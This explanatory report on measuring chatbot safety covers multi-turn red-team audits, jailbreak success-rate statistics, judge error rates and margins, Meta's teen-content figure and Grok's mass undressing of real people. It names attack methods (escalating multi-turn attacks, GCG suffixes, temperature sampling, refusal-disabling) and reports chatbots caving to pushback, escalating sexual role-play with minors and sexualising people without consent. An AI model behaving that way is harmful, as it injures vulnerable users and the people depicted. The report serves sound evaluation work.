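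Most of these experiments imitate an attacker, but conversations with a struggling teenager can go wrong too. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from the company Vals AI and Stanford University, covers 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot APIs, with and without a system prompt about teenage users. The researchers kept the scenario the same and varied how the teenager responded. Without the prompt, chatbots failed to respect boundaries on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse 10 to 12 percentage points more often when the teenager pushed back on an answer. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots. Saying "but that doesn't help me" is not an attack, so this result is more relevant to families than most jailbreak scores.

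Some harm is not visible in any single reply. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a test with simulated patients in which repeated comfort gradually makes the user dependent on the chatbot, without any obvious violation. Average scores can hide such a pattern. Kirgis and colleagues found that conversations with nearly the same average level of bad behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. A conversation that gets steadily worse is more worrying than one that starts badly and recovers, but both can have the same average score.

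### What a mode changes

A mode can alter any of the layers around the model. The simplest kind adds a system prompt with a new persona and new limits, without changing the model. A company can also tighten or loosen the filters. OpenAI, for instance, applies stronger blocking to minors and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

A product setting can also change which model responds, as OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations does. If one mode does worse than another, the cause may be a weaker model rather than the mode's instructions. Testers should record the model's name if the product shows it, and check it again later in the conversation.

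An age gate controls who can turn on the mode. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that none of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI verified age at sign-up. OpenAI and Meta estimate age from account activity and other signals, while Anthropic asks for proof if it later suspects that a Claude user is under 18. Google lets parents turn on Gemini for children under 13. An age-estimation system has little data on a new account, so the same mode may be open to a new user and closed to an established one.

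When an adult turns on a mode for erotic role-play and gets erotic role-play, that is a policy finding. The product did what its maker intended, though critics can argue that the maker should have chosen differently. One conversation and a copy of the rules are usually enough evidence. When Grok's companion for teenagers produced explicit content, that was a robustness finding, because the product's limits had failed. Readers then need to know how long the conversation was, what the tester tried and how often it worked.

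Combining the two in one failure rate would make a product with an openly adult mode look as if its safeguards had failed. It would also hide failures of the age gate, where a child reaches an adult mode that is working as designed. If the company hasn't published a mode's limits, the tester should ask for them before deciding what kind of failure occurred.

### The Canadian audit

Steel and colleagues, at McGill University in Montreal, tested whole chatbot products over several turns. They published the audit in June 2026, two weeks after the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies safety duties. The audit covered six of the bill's seven categories of harm: non-consensual intimate images, bullying of children, encouraging children to self-harm, hatred, violence, and terrorism. They left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status, and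 did not test sexual role-play.

One language model played a determined user who started with an innocent subject and escalated over as many as 20 turns. Another model scored how specific and convincing the harmful content was, on a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1. An attack counted as successful if it scored at least 0.75, which a reply could reach by getting four out of five for both specificity and convincingness. The team ran 60 valid attacks on each system, half in English and half in French. Of the 420 attacks in total, 145 (35%) succeeded.

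| Product | Success through the API | Success in the consumer app | Model in the app |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | Mostly a smaller model than the API's |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | The API's model 60% of the time, otherwise a lighter one |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | The same as the API's |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | Unknown |

ChatGPT showed the clearest difference between app and API, but the cause is uncertain. The team's free account got GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 otherwise, while the API ran GPT-5.3-chat. The app's safeguards, the different models or both could explain its lower rate of successful attacks. Gemini's app added no visible protection. Claude offers the cleanest comparison because the app and the API both used Haiku 4.5, but the difference of one successful attack versus four could easily be due to chance. The team also reached the APIs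 through a broker, OpenRouter, whose routing may have affected the results.

Meta AI's low rate reflects a filter that blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The audit didn't penalise unnecessary refusals, so blocking harmless messages didn't hurt its score. The low rate shows that the filter was effective against these attacks, but it is little evidence of how Meta AI behaves when the filter lets a conversation continue for an hour.

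The audit also can't show how much the extra turns mattered. It plots the highest score each attack has reached so far, a line that can never fall and can rise even if the safeguards stay equally strong. ChatGPT usually complied with requests for deepfake tools and bullying messages within a turn or two, so a short test would have caught those failures. Single-message attacks on the same goals would have provided the missing comparison with little extra work.

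Products offered a crisis resource in 49 of 84 self-harm conversations, and in 86% of those 49 they did so by the fourth turn. If a resource hadn't appeared by then, it rarely appeared at all. Three of the 49 conversations also contained harmful content, so a tester who stopped when the resource appeared could have recorded a pass too soon.

Repeating an attack changed the result in 27% of the combinations of system, goal and language. A new version of Gemini's model also appeared during the audit. The overall success rate through the API rose only from 58% to 62%, but successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while bullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Each category had few attempts, but swings that large suggest that a nearly unchanged average can hide real changes.

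### What a systematic test has to add

Testers should deliberately vary session length. A team could score replies 1, 6, 20 and 50, then compare the results with the same number of fresh attempts at the same goal. If the long conversation produced no more harmful replies than the fresh attempts, extra tries would be a likelier explanation for them than length. Another set of conversations could contain harmless talk until the final request, which would separate the effect of length from that of persistence. Testers should also keep going after the first failure to find out whether the chatbot recovers.

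A test report has to include the test's rules. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts a new conversation, whether the attacker can see hidden policy signals, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed task. Without these details, readers can't compare success rates from different tests.

Testers need to run the same core conversations in every mode and judge each mode by its own limits. They should include companion apps in the comparison. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that no existing benchmark puts companion apps and general-purpose chatbots through identical conversations, so claims that one kind is safer compare results from different tests.

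Aged accounts and memory are the hardest conditions to add to a test, and most tests deliberately exclude them. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to stop one conversation from influencing the next, and Steel and colleagues started with fresh accounts. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes the personalisation that can change the answers a real user gets.

A better design would compare a new account with one that has weeks of ordinary use and another that has weeks of sensitive conversations, with memory on and off. Some tests should put the warning sign in one chat and the risky request in a later one, because OpenAI's safety summaries are designed for that situation. Comparing new and used accounts would also help explain why parental alerts reached only the older accounts in Common Sense Media's tests.

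Steel and colleagues spent only about $42 on API calls for their whole audit, not counting the computer that ran the attacker. Accounts are harder to get than API access because companies use phone verification and device checks to stop people from opening them in bulk, and a realistic history takes weeks to build. Developers could create test accounts with artificial histories much faster, so they are better placed than outsiders to run this part of the test.

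## What can one transcript or one failure rate prove?

Testers may cover many modes and accounts, but they usually publish a transcript or a percentage. A transcript can prove that a chatbot is able to produce a particular output. If a company claims that its chatbot cannot produce sexual role-play for a 13-year-old's account, one verified conversation in which it does so refutes the claim, even if the chatbot refuses in every other conversation.

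One transcript proves that a chatbot can fail but tells readers almost nothing about how often it does. The same transcript could come from a chatbot that fails every second time or from one that fails once in 100,000 tries. Companies are more likely to reply that a failure is rare or that the tester forced it than to claim it is impossible. Meta, for example, called The Wall Street Journal's tests "manufactured". A transcript alone can't refute either reply.

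A transcript is more informative if the tester states how many tries it took. A failure on the only try suggests that the problem isn't very rare, because one try is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs in fewer than 5% of conversations. But readers also need to know how many other people were trying. If 100 people each try once and the failure rate is 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees a failure, and that person's screenshot will probably be the only one anybody shares.

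### How much a clean result rules out

A chatbot that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all n tries come out clean is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n clean tries, a tester can therefore put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, since surgeons might otherwise conclude too much from a run of operations without a complication. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for more than 30 cases.

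With no failures in 300 tries, the limit is 1%. In Anthropic's election test, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a failure on one in 100 requests of that kind. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 tries without a failure, which is feasible through an API but not on a phone.

A small number of tries rules out much less than a large number. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's API test of ChatGPT, 24 of the 60 prompts never produced a harmful response in 20 tries each. For any one of those prompts, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is still about 14%.

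When a study reports zero events, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions apply to chatbots. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 tries with no failures doubles from 1% to 2%. And a test of 300 single messages sets no limit on the failure rate an hour into a conversation.

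The same reasoning applies to a retest after a company announces a fix. When The Atlantic's reporter went back to Gemini, it refused her innocent-sounding task on two accounts. If that task had worked only half the time before the change, two refusals in a row would happen a quarter of the time even if nothing had been fixed. Ten in a row would happen about once in 1,000 times, so a few more minutes of testing could have made the evidence much stronger.

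### A best transcript and a one-try rate answer different questions

If each try has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This grows quickly even when p is small:

| Chance of failure on one try | At least one in 10 tries | At least one in 50 tries | At least one in 300 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
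| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

A reporter who tries 300 times will almost certainly get a shocking transcript from a chatbot that fails 5% of the time, and very probably from one that fails 1% of the time. The two articles might look much the same. A developer that sends each request once would report failure rates of 5% and 1%, and could fairly describe the second chatbot as much safer.

The reporter and the developer are both right. The reporter found out whether a persistent person will eventually get the content, and the developer measured how often a single request gets it, so neither result refutes the other. The first result matters more to someone worried about a determined attacker, and the second to someone worried about a child who asks once.

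The formula works for a single prompt, but an average over many prompts can be misleading. A one-try failure rate of 20% could mean that every prompt works a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do. With 50 tries per prompt, practically every prompt would work at least once in the first case, but still only 20% would in the second.

CCDH's API results were close to the second case. CCDH sent each prompt 20 times, and 53% of all responses were harmful, but only 60% of prompts produced at least one harmful response.

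### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that researchers often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. The team borrows from statistics the idea of an estimand, which is the quantity a study is trying to estimate. In an opinion poll, the estimand is the share of all voters who support a candidate, and a poll result of 52% is an estimate of it.

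An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which here includes the rule for what counts as success. Researchers also have to specify how they count repeated tries.

Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first conceptual coherence, which means it makes sense to compare the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this condition, and recruiting more patients wouldn't help. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate accurately measures its estimand.

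Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on a version of Meta's Llama 2. One attack, GCG, adds a string of odd characters to the request and refines that string over 500 steps. The researchers generated one reply per goal with the refined string. The other, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control randomness. For each goal, the researchers generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, had a scoring model pick the most promising of the 392, and counted the goal as met if that reply succeeded. They reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

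The comparison gives GCG one try but takes the best of 392 tries for Generation Exploitation. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these figures can't show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, by testing 392 of the strings it produces along the way.

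They also repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 replies per request at each setting. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they'd had almost none, and a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

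Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeating a request would work without a jailbreak. In an earlier study, Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked. For their baseline, they sent each of 160 plain requests once, and 31% succeeded on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%.

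The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't exactly comparable. A temperature of 2.0 also makes replies far more random than most users would want, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers who claim a new jailbreak works should show that it beats asking the plain question the same number of times.

Readers can also check how many attempts the attacker had in developers' reports. Anthropic reports a 7.1% success rate for prompt injection against Claude Haiku 5.5 when the attacker has 15 attempts. If another company reported 5% for single attempts, its model could easily be more vulnerable.

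Problems with measurement validity often start with the prompts. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests asked for things like an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A chatbot that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without having done anything wrong.

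Comparisons between kinds of harm are also doubtful, because researchers rarely have a way to make the prompts on one subject as difficult as those on another. Meta's internal report gave failure rates of 66.8% for child sexual exploitation and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm, but its red team may have written harder tests for the first subject, so the difference doesn't establish that the product was weaker there.

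Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these demands to testing that only looks for examples. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable without any measurement, because it can prove that a failure is possible and reveal problems nobody had thought of. They object to turning the results into a rate and then ranking products by it.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. For a test with one reply per goal, the combined effect is:

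E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true attack success rate, the share of replies that meet the criterion. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those replies that the judge flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the other replies that it flags. E(ASR) is the expected attack success rate, the average result over many runs of the test.

When real failures are rare, false positives can outnumber them. Suppose that 1% of replies are harmful (α = 0.01) and that the judge catches 90% of them (TPR = 0.9) but also flags 5% of harmless replies (FPR = 0.05). Out of 10,000 replies, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured failure rate is 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged replies are harmful, even though the judge classifies about 95% of all replies correctly.

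If the researchers know the judge's true and false positive rates, they can calculate the true failure rate: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). At low failure rates, the result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the researchers in this example took it to be 4% instead of 5%, they would estimate a true failure rate of 2.2%, more than double the correct figure. A team that reports very low failure rates therefore has to measure its judge's false positive rate precisely, which means having people read a large sample of harmless replies.

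The same judge can also make different mistakes on different products. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second. Researchers who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference. In one study that the team cites, two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made such errors with other models.

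This matters when the change between versions of a model is small. Anthropic reported that the rate of harmful replies to single requests about disordered eating rose from 3.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.4% with Opus 5.5. The increase may well be real, but the judge could also have produced it by wrongly flagging slightly more of the new model's harmless replies, perhaps because their style had changed. Having people label a few hundred replies from each model would help distinguish the two explanations.

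False positives also add up over repeated tries. If a judge flags 5% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe chatbot has a 92% chance of "failing" at least once in 50 tries. The more tries an attack uses, the more these mistakes inflate its measured success rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models and had people label 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but the distribution of scores fits only this reading.) One method, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 versions of each request with small random changes to the characters. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected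 each method's success rate for the share of flagged replies that were actually harmful.

The researchers also tested four well-known safety judges on a balanced selection of these replies, and on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer. The researchers propose collecting several flagged replies for each goal before counting it as met.

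Their headline result is easy to overstate. The human labellers saw only replies that one judge had flagged, so the sample left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. The correction can lower a success rate but never raise it, because nobody checked for harmful replies that the judge had missed.

### Eight judges, the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, included the easy cases. They first reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming to find out how researchers decide what is harmful. Only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the judging model classified as harmful.

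The team then applied eight judges from these papers to identical replies. They used GCG to attack two small Llama models with 520 requests each. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies by a written rule and counted 48 successful attacks (4.6%). For the same 520 replies by Llama 3, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and their rates for the other model fell within that range.

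Wan and colleagues published each judge's misses and false alarms, from which it is possible to calculate the error rates in the formula. These are the results for five of the eight judges, with both models combined:

| Judge | Harmful replies caught (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Success rate reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 39 (81%) | 8 (0.8%) | 4.5% |
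| Llama Guard 3 | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 5.6% |
| List of refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) | 6.5% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate of 5.6% is fairly close to the human rate of 4.6%, but only because its mistakes nearly cancel out. It missed 35 of the 48 harmful replies and flagged 45 harmless ones. A reader who saw only the overall rate would think this judge worked well.

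The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. The human labels showed little difference, with 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Llama 3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier (1.9%, against 4.4% for Llama 2) and more dangerous under OpenAI Moderation (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation, which reads the reply without the request, flagged many of Llama 3's refusals to help with bombs or other weapons.

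Judges disagree partly about what counts as harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged the story for violence and two treated it as a joke. Results also depend on the cutoff. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted. Either cutoff is acceptable, but readers can't compare success rates across studies without knowing the cutoff each one used.

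All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but the 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. Automated judges seem to handle obvious refusals well and borderline replies badly. Their errors matter little when failures are common and obvious, but they can account for most of a failure rate of a few per cent.

Large differences remained whichever judge was used. The team also tried an attack that disables the model's internal mechanism for refusing, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the judge. So the gap CCDH found between Claude, which gave usable help with planned violence in 31% of its replies, and Perplexity, which did so in 100%, probably doesn't depend on small differences in how replies are labelled.

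Wan and colleagues used small, older models and English requests, and only one person labelled the replies. Another reader might have labelled some of them differently, and the team treats the labels as a reference point, not as the truth. With only 48 successes, each judge's catch rate is also uncertain. But the judges' disagreements with one another don't depend on those labels.

### How wide is the margin around CCDH's 53%?

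Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate labelled the ChatGPT responses by hand, so the weaknesses of automated judges don't affect their 53% figure. The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called the harmful outputs "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". The data support "reproducible" well, but how precise the 53% is depends on what it is applied to.

If the 1,200 responses were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±3 percentage points. But they came from 60 prompts, sent 20 times each, and responses to the same prompt tend to agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how to allow for this with clustered standard errors. The effective number of observations is usually somewhere between 60, if responses to the same prompt always agree, and 1,200, if they are unrelated.

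*GYROval* (2026) gives a simple version of the adjustment, the design effect: 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the number of responses per prompt, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly responses to the same prompt agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). With 20 responses per prompt and perfect agreement, the design effect is 20, so the 1,200 responses carry no more information than 60 and the margin grows to about ±13 points.

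CCDH didn't publish ρ, but its counts leave little room for doubt. Since 24 prompts had no harmful responses and the other 36 shared all 638, the margin must be between about ±11 and ±13 points however those 638 were divided. Each margin answers a different question:

| Margin around 53% | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About ±1.5 points or less | The same 60 prompts, sent 20 times each to the same version of the model |
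| About ±3 points | A study with 1,200 separately chosen prompts and one response to each, which CCDH didn't run |
| About ±11 to ±13 points | A new set of 60 prompts of the kind that CCDH's researchers would write |

The first margin helps check whether OpenAI has changed the model. If CCDH sent the same prompts again and got 45%, randomness alone probably wouldn't explain the difference. The widest margin suits a general claim about how ChatGPT handles such questions, and it assumes that the 60 prompts are a fair sample of them. None of the three margins applies to what teenagers actually ask, because CCDH didn't draw its prompts from real use.

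The margins for individual subjects are even wider. The 66% for eating disorders and the 44% for suicide and self-harm are based on only 20 prompts each. If repeats of the same prompt always agreed, the difference would be about 13 prompts to nine, which could easily be chance. The usual formulas also become unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the ordinary method based on the central limit theorem for small or clustered tests.

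Software can do these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone Python tool that estimates the margin by repeatedly drawing whole groups of responses from the data, so that 20 answers to one question aren't treated as answers to 20 separate questions. A better test design helps more than better software, though. CCDH could have collected the same 1,200 responses by sending 600 prompts twice each, and the margin would have been about ±4 points even if both responses to each prompt always agreed. But writing 600 good prompts is much more work, and two tries per prompt would have revealed less about which failures are reliable.

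Comparisons between products depend less on the choice of prompts if every product gets the same ones. CCDH's test of ten chatbots had only 18 scenarios, so the 31% for Claude is quite uncertain as a general figure. But an unusually hard scenario was hard for all ten, which removes much of that uncertainty from the difference between Claude and Perplexity.

### What evidence does each claim need?

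The four claims below are common in articles and company statements about chatbot safety. Each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "It can happen" | One verified transcript, with the product, account age, mode and date |
| "It happens often" | A count of every try, over many prompts fixed in advance, with checked labels and a margin that allows for repeats of the same prompt |
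| "Product A is safer than product B" | The same prompts, number of tries and success rule for both products, a check of the judge's mistakes on each, and a margin for the difference |
| "The fix worked" | The original approach and new variations of it, tried before and after the change on the same kind of account, with enough clean tries afterwards to rule out the old failure rate |

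## Do staged tests show what ordinary users will meet?

The best objection companies have to outside testing is that testers push a product into situations its users rarely create, so even a verified failure, with every attempt counted, may be one that hardly any real user would meet. Meta raised this objection in April 2025, after reporters had got sexual role-play from Meta AI on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that this use of the product was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also said that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 got through Meta AI and AI Studio, its tool for building characters (reported in Dataconomy, 2025).

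The reporters and Meta could both be right, because they measured different things. The reporters tested whether a willing teenager could get sexual content. Meta calculated the share of all its replies to teenagers that contained it, and those replies presumably included a lot of homework help and small talk.

Meta's share depends on how often teenagers ask as well as on how often the chatbot complies. If teenagers asked for sexual content in one message in 5,000 and the chatbot always complied, the share would be 0.02%. It would be the same if they asked in one message in 500 and the chatbot refused nine times out of ten. Most parents would think the second product much safer, but they can't tell from Meta's figure which one their children are using.

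This also explains how Meta's red team could report a 66.8% failure rate for child sexual exploitation that June, on a product that Meta says it never launched. Red teams mostly send requests that the model should refuse, which ordinary users rarely do.

### What 0.02% could mean for teenagers

The percentage doesn't show how many teenagers got sexual replies, or how many each one got. The table below is a hypothetical example with one million users under 18. The 0.02% figure comes from Meta, but the numbers of users and replies are invented.

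| Average replies per user in 30 days | Expected sexual replies per user | Sexual replies across a million users | Users affected if the replies fall at random | Users affected if they come in role-plays of 50 replies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.004 | 4,000 | About 4,000 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 20,000 | About 19,800 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 200,000 | About 181,000 | 4,000 |

With 100 replies each, the million users receive 100 million replies, of which 20,000 are sexual, an average of one for every 50 users. If those 20,000 were spread randomly among users, about 2% of users would get one, and nearly all of them would get only one. If they came in role-plays of 50 replies each, 400 users would have a long sexual conversation and the other 999,600 would see none of these replies.

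The second pattern is probably closer to the truth, since a role-play consists of many replies on the same subject. The average obscures this pattern because it also counts replies to teenagers who ask about algebra. If Meta persuaded more teenagers to use the chatbot for homework, the percentage would fall without any benefit to the 400.

Nobody outside Meta has checked the figure. An outside researcher would need to know what Meta counted as sexual content, including whether a romantic scene that stopped at kissing qualified. They would also need to know which 30 days the figure covered, because Meta changed the product after hearing from the Journal. The count might also leave out teenagers registered as adults.

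Meta's method of detecting such content matters too. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that when a kind of conversation is very rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

If Meta's figure is accurate, sexual content was a tiny part of what its chatbots wrote to teenagers, but that doesn't make the reporters' conversations hypothetical. People familiar with the work told the Journal that users turned to Meta's AI personas mainly for "companionship", often with romantic overtones, despite the company's efforts to steer them towards travel plans and homework. A tester who starts a romantic role-play with such a character is using it much as other people do.

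### Which staged failures ordinary users are likely to meet

Meta's objection is right about failures that take rare skill or unusual persistence. GCG, an attack that refines a string of odd characters over 500 steps, can show how well a model resists a determined attacker, but it is almost no evidence of what a 13-year-old will see in an app. By Microsoft's count, only about 1% of Bing chats had 50 or more messages, so a failure that appeared only after an hour would have affected few users, though long conversations are normal on companion apps.

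The number of steps is therefore one of the first things to look for in a test. Meta's spokesman described people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products", but Meta's own testers had seen the AI break its rules "within a few prompts". The Journal's reporters tested for months, but they may not have needed months, or even hours, to get any one failure. The Journal could have answered most of this part of Meta's complaint by publishing the number of messages before each failure.

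It also matters whether the user or the chatbot escalated the conversation. A chatbot that produces explicit material only when asked mainly affects teenagers who go looking for it, while one that escalates on its own can also expose those who only wanted a romantic story or somebody to talk to. Meta's chatbots escalated on their own in some of the Journal's conversations, so "manufactured" is a poor description of those.

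Real teenagers probably don't often begin by stating their age and school grade, so this part of the Journal's method was somewhat artificial. But knowing the age gave the chatbot an extra reason to refuse. A chatbot that continues anyway is unlikely to be more careful with a 13-year-old who never mentions their age.

Some failures take no skill to trigger. In *SAFE-Teen*, for example, failures became more common when a simulated teenager pushed back on an answer.

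Anyone may also be able to produce a failure that only experts could produce a month earlier. Once somebody posts a method, thousands of people can copy it without understanding why it works.

### Grok's image tools, in a test and in real use

Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so outsiders can rarely compare a staged test with what users do. Grok is an exception because its account on X posts pictures publicly.

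In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge tried Grok Imagine, xAI's new image and video generator (*Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes*, 2025). The reporter asked for a picture of Taylor Swift at a music festival, chose one of the results, selected the "spicy" preset to turn it into a video and confirmed a birth year. The video showed Swift topless. This was the reporter's first attempt, and the request hadn't mentioned nudity.

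By the criteria above, ordinary users were very likely to meet this failure. It took only a few taps, the tool added the nudity itself, and the age check required no proof. The result also broke xAI's rules, which banned pornographic depictions of real people. Elon Musk said users had made more than 34 million images with the tool that week. If only 0.02% of them had been sexualised pictures of real people, that would still have been more than 6,800 images.

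The reporter also found that direct requests to Grok for nude pictures produced blank squares and that the "spicy" preset didn't always add nudity. The tool made realistic pictures of children but added only harmless movement when the reporter tried to animate them.

Around the new year, users of X began asking the @grok account to alter photographs of real people, usually women, to show them wearing less or posing sexually. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times report, dates the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

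Several teams counted the results. The best-known estimate appears in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that over 24 hours Grok posted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or removed people's clothes. The other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics analysed 20,000 images from the days around the start of the surge. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly later period.

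| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "undressing" images | 85% | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 11,400 |
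| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | Not estimated |

The Times published a total of 1.8 million images, and CCDH published a total of about three million. Dividing each total by the length of the period it covers gives the hourly rates in the table. The shares differ partly because CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the Times counted only women. The Times also described its estimate as conservative. But the hourly rates are all within a factor of two, which is close agreement for different people using different methods.

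The estimate for children is less certain. The Decoder reports that CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to 23,338 on X. Random sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any mistakes by the AI system that helped sort the images.

SpaceDaily points out that CCDH also didn't say how many images users had made without the consent of the people shown. Bouchaud's data suggest that consent was unusual. Of the replies that mentioned @grok, 97.5% were under somebody else's post, although this figure includes questions to the chatbot as well as requests for pictures.

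In mid-January, Musk offered a different explanation on X. He wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refused to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might occasionally do something unexpected. TechRadar's *‘It will refuse to produce anything illegal’* reprints the post. Hacking may explain rare cases that got past a working safeguard, but it doesn't explain the millions of other pictures. Bouchaud found that the most common words in users' requests were simple verbs, pronouns and the names of garments. About 8,500 different users requested the 20,000 images in that sample, so a small group of experts can't have been responsible.

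The Verge's test correctly showed that Grok would undress a real person for a user with no special skill. But it gave little idea of who the victims would be, since only 6% of the pictures in Bouchaud's sample showed recognisable public figures. Staged tests can also understate a risk as well as exaggerate it. This one made Grok look safer for children than it turned out to be, because the reporter was using a different tool, months earlier.

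No test could have predicted the date or size of the surge either. The number of images rose at least fourteenfold within days, and a change in users' behaviour can explain most of that without any change to the model. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Grok cites evidence that people had been requesting such pictures since June or July 2025. An accurate count from early December would probably have made the problem look minor and been useless by New Year's Day. Meta's 0.02% has the same weakness, since it describes what teenagers asked for in one month.

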